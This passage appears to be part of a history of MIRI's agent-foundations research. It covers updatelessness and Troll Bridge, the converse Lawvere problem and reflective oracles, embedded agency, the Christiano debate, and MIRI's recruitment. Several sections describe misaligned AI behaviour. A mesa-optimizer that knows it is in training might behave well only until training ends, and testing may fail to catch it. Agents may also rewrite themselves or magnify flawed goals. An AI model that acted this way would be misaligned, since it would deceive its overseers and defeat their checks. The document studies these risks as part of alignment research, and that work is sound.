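The agent almost always takes 10, because if the bit is 1 it can no longer influence what it would have done on seeing 0, and if the bit is 0 there is no large reward to win. Yet before learning the bit, it would have preferred to commit to taking 5 on seeing 0, so it would rewrite itself if it could. Garrabrant compared the situation to poker, and to people who keep a secret better by acting the same way whether or not they have one.

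Ordinary updateless decision theory solves this problem by going back to the agent's prior beliefs about the bit. A logical inductor has no prior of this kind. Garrabrant had tried to supply one with "universal inductors", a variant that provides genuine probability distributions, but they didn't work for this purpose.

Garrabrant published these obstacles on 17 April 2017, about three weeks after attending the March workshop. The link between the two is an inference, and not a strong one, because the workshop mainly introduced newcomers to existing research agendas.

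Later work has made the updatelessness obstacle look harder. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a forum post based largely on a discussion with Abram Demski, describes a predictor that bets on a distant binary digit of π. If the digit has one value, the predictor asks the agent for $1. If it has the other, the predictor pays the agent $2, provided that the agent would have paid in the first case. To find out whether the agent would have paid, the predictor has to simulate it in a world where π is different. The predictor could falsify the agent's most obvious calculation of the digit, but an inductor's traders compute the digit in countless ways, some of them disguised or self-checking. Falsifying all of them would mean changing the rest of mathematics. The agent's reward then depends on how it calculates the digit rather than on what it decides. If that is right, logical updatelessness may not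 have a clean definition, and agents would have to choose a policy early or modify themselves instead.

Demski addressed the other obstacle in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He rejected forced exploration because it would eventually make an agent press a button that destroys the world, if it had one. He preferred agents that experiment only when they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by getting it. He also argued that an agent's estimates of what its actions would cause should match its conditional probabilities, since otherwise someone can offer it a series of bets on which it is certain to lose.

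However, agents that rely on conditional probabilities alone fail a problem called Troll Bridge. Crossing the bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll will blow up the bridge, for a loss of 10, if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent. By an argument like Löb's, the agent can prove that crossing would be bad, so it never crosses. Demski proposed that the two kinds of estimate should agree in real situations but could differ inside the hypothetical reasoning that the proof depends on. He had not worked out a theory that does this, and wrote that none of the proposals he discussed would handle updateless problems. Both of Garrabrant's obstacles still appear to be open.

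### The converse Lawvere problem

Garrabrant posed a more purely mathematical question in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017). Suppose that every agent observes one other agent and then chooses between two actions, possibly at random. An agent's policy is a function that gives, for each agent it might observe, the probability that it takes the first action. Garrabrant wanted a space X of agents in which small changes to an agent make only small changes to its policy, and in which every continuous policy belongs to some agent. Formally, the problem is whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection (a map that reaches every member of its target) from X to the space of continuous functions from X to [0,1].

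Such a space would describe agents that can respond to one another in any continuous way, without ranking them so that each reasons only about simpler ones. At first sight it seems impossible, since there are usually far more functions on a set than members of it. The usual proofs of this rest on a theorem by William Lawvere, for which Bauer (2019) gives a short argument. Let *e* assign to each member of a set A a function from A to B, so that every function from A to B is assigned to some member. Then every map *f* from B to itself has a fixed point, a value that *f* leaves unchanged. To see why, take the function that sends each *x* to *f*(*e*(*x*)(*x*)). This function is assigned to some member *a*, so *e*(*a*)(*a*) = *f*(*e*(*a*)(*a*)).

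Lawvere's theorem would rule out Garrabrant's space if agents could only answer yes or no. One agent would respond to each agent it met with the opposite of the answer that agent gives when it meets itself. When this agent met itself, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is a contradiction. If agents can answer with probabilities, the contradiction disappears, because this agent can answer yes half the time. Every continuous map from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, by a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer, so Lawvere's theorem does not exclude the space. Garrabrant was asking for a partial converse to Lawvere's theorem.

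The interval can't be replaced by a circle, because rotating a circle moves every point. Eisenstat had already shown that the map can't be a homeomorphism, which would match agents and policies one to one and be continuous in both directions. One commenter questioned whether policies should be continuous at all. In the game of matching pennies, the best reply switches abruptly from heads to tails as the opponent's chance of playing heads passes one half, which no continuous policy can do.

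Garrabrant also posed a stronger version, the "Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem", which MIRI announced in its newsletter in May 2017. A solution would provide an agent that cooperates with every opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it. The same space could also contain an agent that cooperates exactly as often as its opponent defects, and when the two met, each would cooperate half the time.

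Eisenstat solved a computational version of both problems in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017). A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. If the true probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. A program that asks whether it is likely to output 1, and then does the opposite, creates no paradox because the oracle says yes half the time and the program outputs 1 half the time.

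Eisenstat replaced continuous functions with functions that a program can compute using such an oracle. The main difficulty is that some programs never halt, and so have no well-defined policy. Eisenstat's method queries the oracle about a program's probability of outputting 1 and repeatedly halves the range. It has an even chance of stopping with an answer at each step, so it ends with probability 1. Programs that already halt keep their original probabilities. A single program can then reproduce any policy in the class, given the right index number. A commenter remarked that this is the familiar property of a universal machine, and Eisenstat agreed. He thought the result was as satisfying as a topological one for the study of agents, but noted that the original questions were still open.

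McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, has since answered the original question in the negative by proving that no such space exists. This also settles the topological form of the stronger version, since any solution to that would solve the original problem too. The proof relies on the fact that Lawvere's argument is constructive and finds the fixed point explicitly, which no fully constructive proof of Brouwer's theorem can do. McCallum obtains a surjection by using two different notions of nearness on the same set of agents, but concedes that the set may be too large for practical use.

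It is unclear which workshop, if any, the problem came from. Garrabrant posted it on 31 March 2017, five days after the March workshop ended, and credits "many conversations" with eleven people. Two of them, Eisenstat and Patrick LaVictoire, attended that workshop, and seven attended the one in November 2016. He also says that Qiaochu Yuan had asked the same question three years earlier. Eisenstat's solution appeared on 30 November 2017, eleven days after a workshop he attended on agent foundations and Paul Christiano's research. MIRI announced the solution and the workshop in the same newsletter without connecting them, and their subjects have little in common.

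In its review of 2017, MIRI said its most significant decision theory results included posing and solving a version of the converse Lawvere problem and developing cooperative oracles. Cooperative oracles are reflective oracles meant to lead players to outcomes that are good for all of them, whereas an ordinary reflective oracle may settle on mutual defection. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* states that the existence proofs for the two kinds were not directly comparable, because those for cooperative oracles involved looking for a consistent solution among the players' strategies rather than among possible oracles. MIRI rated its decision theory progress in 2017 at 3 out of 5, or "modest", the same as in 2015 and 2016.

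Reflective oracles have remained in use. In the summer of 2016, MIRI announced a paper that applied them to the grain of truth problem, which asks how players can hold beliefs that give some probability to the others' actual strategies (MIRI, 2016). Each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend on their beliefs about it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses a reflective oracle to pick one consistent set of beliefs that all the players know about. A program can approximate these beliefs ever more closely, although it may never be able to calculate how close it has come.

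## Joint workshops, embedded agency and the turn to recruitment

The November 2017 workshop brought together people interested in where two plans for aligning advanced AI might overlap. MIRI wanted to understand good reasoning well enough to design a system around it. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wanted to take whatever methods made AI powerful, such as deep learning, and use them to build equally powerful systems that act in ways a person would approve of. The person could review a small fraction of the system's decisions in depth, perhaps spending a day on a choice that the system made in a second. Other AI systems could help with the review, so people could supervise systems that do far more work than people could do themselves.

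Christiano had already questioned how urgent MIRI's research problems were, in comments on Garrabrant's 2016 post "Updatelessness and Son of X". Garrabrant had objected that it is hard to reason about the agent that X would turn itself into. Christiano answered that this makes X unsatisfying to study, but not obviously dangerous to build. He argued that if people trust X's decisions, they should trust its decision to replace itself, and if they don't, they are in trouble anyway.

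He accepted that a poor decision theory would do some harm, but thought it much more pressing to work out how to run a powerful search, or learn from limited data, without producing a misaligned system. Failure there seemed to him more likely to be fatal, and both MIRI's agendas and his own needed a solution. He did not expect progress on decision theory or logical induction to make those problems much easier. He also saw a reasonable chance that a better understanding of systems guided by human approval would make work on decision theory unnecessary, and thought few people had engaged convincingly with this argument.

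Jessica Taylor, who also attended the workshop, had set out MIRI's side of the disagreement in two posts. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the second. Taylor distinguished reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning that arises in parts they don't. For example, the designers of AlphaGo understood how the Go-playing program searched through possible moves, but not how its trained network suggested them. MIRI expected the first AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future to be good at long-term planning. It also expected ordinary AI development to produce this ability in the parts that nobody understands, probably with an arbitrary goal. MIRI therefore hoped to find simple principles behind good planning, so that designers could build it into the parts they understand.

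Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor led to the second post, doubted the first step most. He thought the first such systems might plan only within limited domains, as AlphaGo does. Soares clarified that he did not think designers had to understand good reasoning to build a powerful AI, and said he would worry less if they had to. Taylor conceded that MIRI's choice of topics, such as decision theory, rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

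In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) said that the developers in any project building such a system should be able to explain what problem each part is working on and why the parts are safe together. MIRI did not expect that most approaches could be aligned after the fact without delays of several years.

Taylor thought the two plans might complement each other. People can reason well about things they can't quickly check, such as distant galaxies, and a useful AI would have to do the same. Christiano mostly agreed that MIRI's kind of theoretical work was a good way to study this ability, though he would have done it differently. Theorists might describe an ideal but impractical method, and Christiano's techniques could then train a practical system to approximate it. Wei Dai, another participant, was more pessimistic than either side. Dai expected people to need a lot of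 help working out what they really value, and expected aligned AI to cost more to build and maintain than unaligned AI.

These arguments give a good idea of what the group had to discuss, but no participant seems to have published an account of the meeting. The meeting did not end the disagreement. In 2018 MIRI published "Challenges to Paul Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal", and AI Impacts' later interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as still "messy".

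### Embedded agency

In 2017 Garrabrant reorganised the agent foundations agenda into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. MIRI called its new attention to subsystem alignment one of its more significant research shifts that year, and traced it to earlier discussions, including a piece each by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Taylor. The four categories appeared in the fundraising appeal, under slightly different names, less than two weeks after the November workshop. Garrabrant, Christiano and Taylor all attended the workshop, but no source connects the new categories to it.

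Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, present the four as parts of one problem. They first published the text as a series of forum posts, which MIRI (2018) announced as complete in November 2018. They compare two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game from outside it. He affects the game only through the controller and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can change herself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, is like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so it cannot belong to any of the worlds it considers.

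Their main example in decision theory is an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If the agent could prove the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a false condition implies anything. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem that is enough to make it provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the smaller amount. A rich trader caused a similar failure in logical inductors, but here nothing outside the agent is manipulating it.

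A card game shows why an agent might want to be updateless. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and averages a loss of 50 cents a round. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every round. So Alice does better by hiding low cards, even though showing one would save her money in that round. This reasoning requires an earlier self who foresaw every situation, which is unrealistic for an agent that keeps thinking of new possibilities.

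The problem of embedded world-models is how an embedded agent can represent a world larger than itself. Suppose someone must map the route of an unfinished road, and the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. No map can be right, because the map is part of the world it describes. Reflective oracles avoid this kind of paradox, but agents that use them need unlimited computing power.

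A similar difficulty arises in mathematics. An agent could assign a probability to every mathematical statement and adjust the other probabilities whenever it proves one, but its beliefs may then swing wildly instead of settling. Eisenstat found a prior that solves one of the basic problems behind this research. In its review of 2018, MIRI described the result as a Bayesian solution to a problem that had helped motivate non-Bayesian methods such as logical induction.

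Robust delegation concerns how an agent can get a more capable successor to pursue its goals. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor's position to that of someone helping a toddler who is confused about the world and will seem to want almost anything if asked in the right way. Whatever goal the first agent writes down will probably differ from what it wants, and a capable successor will magnify the difference. This is Goodhart's law, which takes several forms. In one, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that is less good than their height suggested. In another, someone mistakes a correlation for a cause and carries an umbrella to make it rain.

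Quantilisation limits the damage from a flawed measure. Suppose that, over some trusted set of actions, the measure is wrong by at most *c* on average. An agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of them will overestimate the value of its choice by at most *c*/*f* on average. If it picks from the top 1%, that limit is 100 times *c*. The designers still have to find a trusted set and estimate *c*. Quantilisation also doesn't seem likely to tile, since the agent has no particular reason to build successors that use it.

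Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. An agent that builds houses might create a part that cares only about stairs. Designers can try to avoid this when they build the parts themselves, but avoiding it is much harder when a search finds the parts. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things. Demski and Garrabrant call a search process found by another search a "mesa-optimizer". If a mesa-optimizer realizes that it is in training, it might behave well only until training ends.

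They use a simple case to show why testing may not reveal this. Suppose a program is safe if it prints 1 forever, and engineers can run programs but can't understand their code. Some unsafe programs print 1 for a very long time before printing a 0. As programs get longer, the longest possible delay grows faster than any computable function, so in the worst case no feasible amount of testing is enough.

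Demski and Garrabrant call *Embedded Agency* "largely a refactoring" of Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda. The two differ mainly in presentation. Soares and Fallenstein listed things that would be useful to know for aligning AI, while Demski and Garrabrant described a central puzzle about how agents work. Like Soares in his reply to Dewey, they did not generally tie each problem to a particular failure. They worried that developers would build powerful systems while relying on confused ideas about what an agent is. They don't mention any MIRI workshop, so any link between the text and the workshops they attended is an inference.

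### The interns' workshop and "Risks from Learned Optimization"

MIRI names only a broad subject for the interns' workshop of July 2018. Its own interns were then partway through a ten-week programme that focused heavily on tiling. In a summer update, MIRI reported that the interns had looked for ways for expected utility maximisers to trust their successors, and had summarised early research on subsystem alignment. MIRI counted six interns in the programme but lists seven MIRI participants at the workshop, and does not explain the difference.

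Several participants published research that year. Alex Appel wrote at least six posts, including "Cooperative Oracles" and "Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles". Alex Mennen wrote "When Wishful Thinking Works" and a post on how to safely observe an AI that is optimising a toy world. Alex Turner, one of the CHAI interns, shared first place with Garrabrant and Demski in a round of the AI Alignment Prize. MIRI does not connect any of this work to the workshop. Its review doesn't give months for the posts, so some may predate the workshop. However, its newsletter announced Appel's "When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well" in November, four months after the workshop.

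The best-known work by anyone who attended is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), on the mesa-optimizers described in *Embedded Agency*. In the paper's terms, outer alignment means giving a system a training objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment means making sure the trained system pursues that objective. Hubinger explains the difference with a system trained to solve mazes. The system might learn to plan routes towards some goal of its own that leads to the exit in every training maze but somewhere else in a new one.

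This paper is a documented output of the MIRI Summer Fellows programme rather than of the July workshop, which Hubinger also attended. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger says that he came across the problem at the programme and started work on it with others there. According to MIRI, the 2018 programme was due to run from 27 June to 14 July, ending six days before the workshop. None of Hubinger's four co-authors was at the workshop. The interns may well have discussed the paper there, but nobody has said so.

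### Recruitment and private research

MIRI ran the fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. In 2017 the programme had 50 applications for 20 places, and in 2018 it had over 170 for 30. The 2018 programme was more mathematical and ended with a "blogathon", in which participants wrote up their ideas. The posts included "Dependent Type Theory and Zero-Shot Reasoning" and one arguing that an AI that learns from human behaviour can't learn values that humans haven't yet worked out. MIRI thought the programme did better than in earlier years at getting into alignment problems and starting lasting collaborations.

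By then MIRI was trying to grow quickly. In December 2017 it planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. Its new lines of research relied on programming and were easier to hire for than agent foundations, which required people whose research taste closely matched MIRI's. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, over two and a half times as much as in 2016, with about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. Spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $3.75 million in 2018, partly because of recruitment.

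The main new events were the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops. MIRI ran eight in 2018 and paid all expenses for the programmers and computer scientists who came. The workshops introduced them to the risks of AI and to safety research, and helped MIRI identify people who might want to join. One of the year's participants joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and MIRI thought that about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI says that attending one of these workshops eventually led Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer, to join its staff. The evidence that these workshops led to hires is much firmer than it is for the research workshops, where several of the people MIRI later hired had known it for years.

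MIRI's public list of research workshops ends in July 2018. Besides MIRI's internal retreats, Benson-Tilsen and Alex Zhu ran an AI safety retreat that year for MIT students and alumni.

By late 2018 MIRI's policy was to keep research private by default. Less of its research became public in 2018 than Garrabrant had expected when he made his predictions for the year. On MIRI's five-point scale, he had predicted a 3 for published progress in both decision theory and embedded world-models, but later gave them a 2 and a 1, respectively. Robust delegation got a 1 instead of the predicted 2, and subsystem alignment got a 2, as predicted. MIRI warned that these scores were a poor measure of its overall progress, and made no new public predictions for 2019.

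### MIRI's later work

Critch left for CHAI in 2018 and became its first research scientist. Hubinger had worked with Christiano at OpenAI before joining MIRI's staff. In the 2020 interview, he said that Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Demski were working on agent foundations at MIRI, while his own work started from existing machine learning methods. Many of his colleagues thought systems built by scaling up those methods were very unlikely to be aligned. Hubinger agreed that inner alignment was the main obstacle but was more hopeful about overcoming it, so part of MIRI's old disagreement with Christiano was now also a disagreement among its own staff.

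Yudkowsky and Soares later stopped focusing on alignment research. According to a colleague, they felt that their past efforts had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue. MIRI turned to persuading other people of the danger from AI. The forum post *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, by an outside commentator, describes MIRI's aim as stopping research on artificial general intelligence. The commentator adds that MIRI expects this effort to fail but considers the alternatives worse, and that experienced researchers such as Christiano are much less pessimistic.

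In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One critic complained that MIRI had not answered Christiano's objection based on selective breeding, in which breeders, unlike natural evolution, can choose the character they want.
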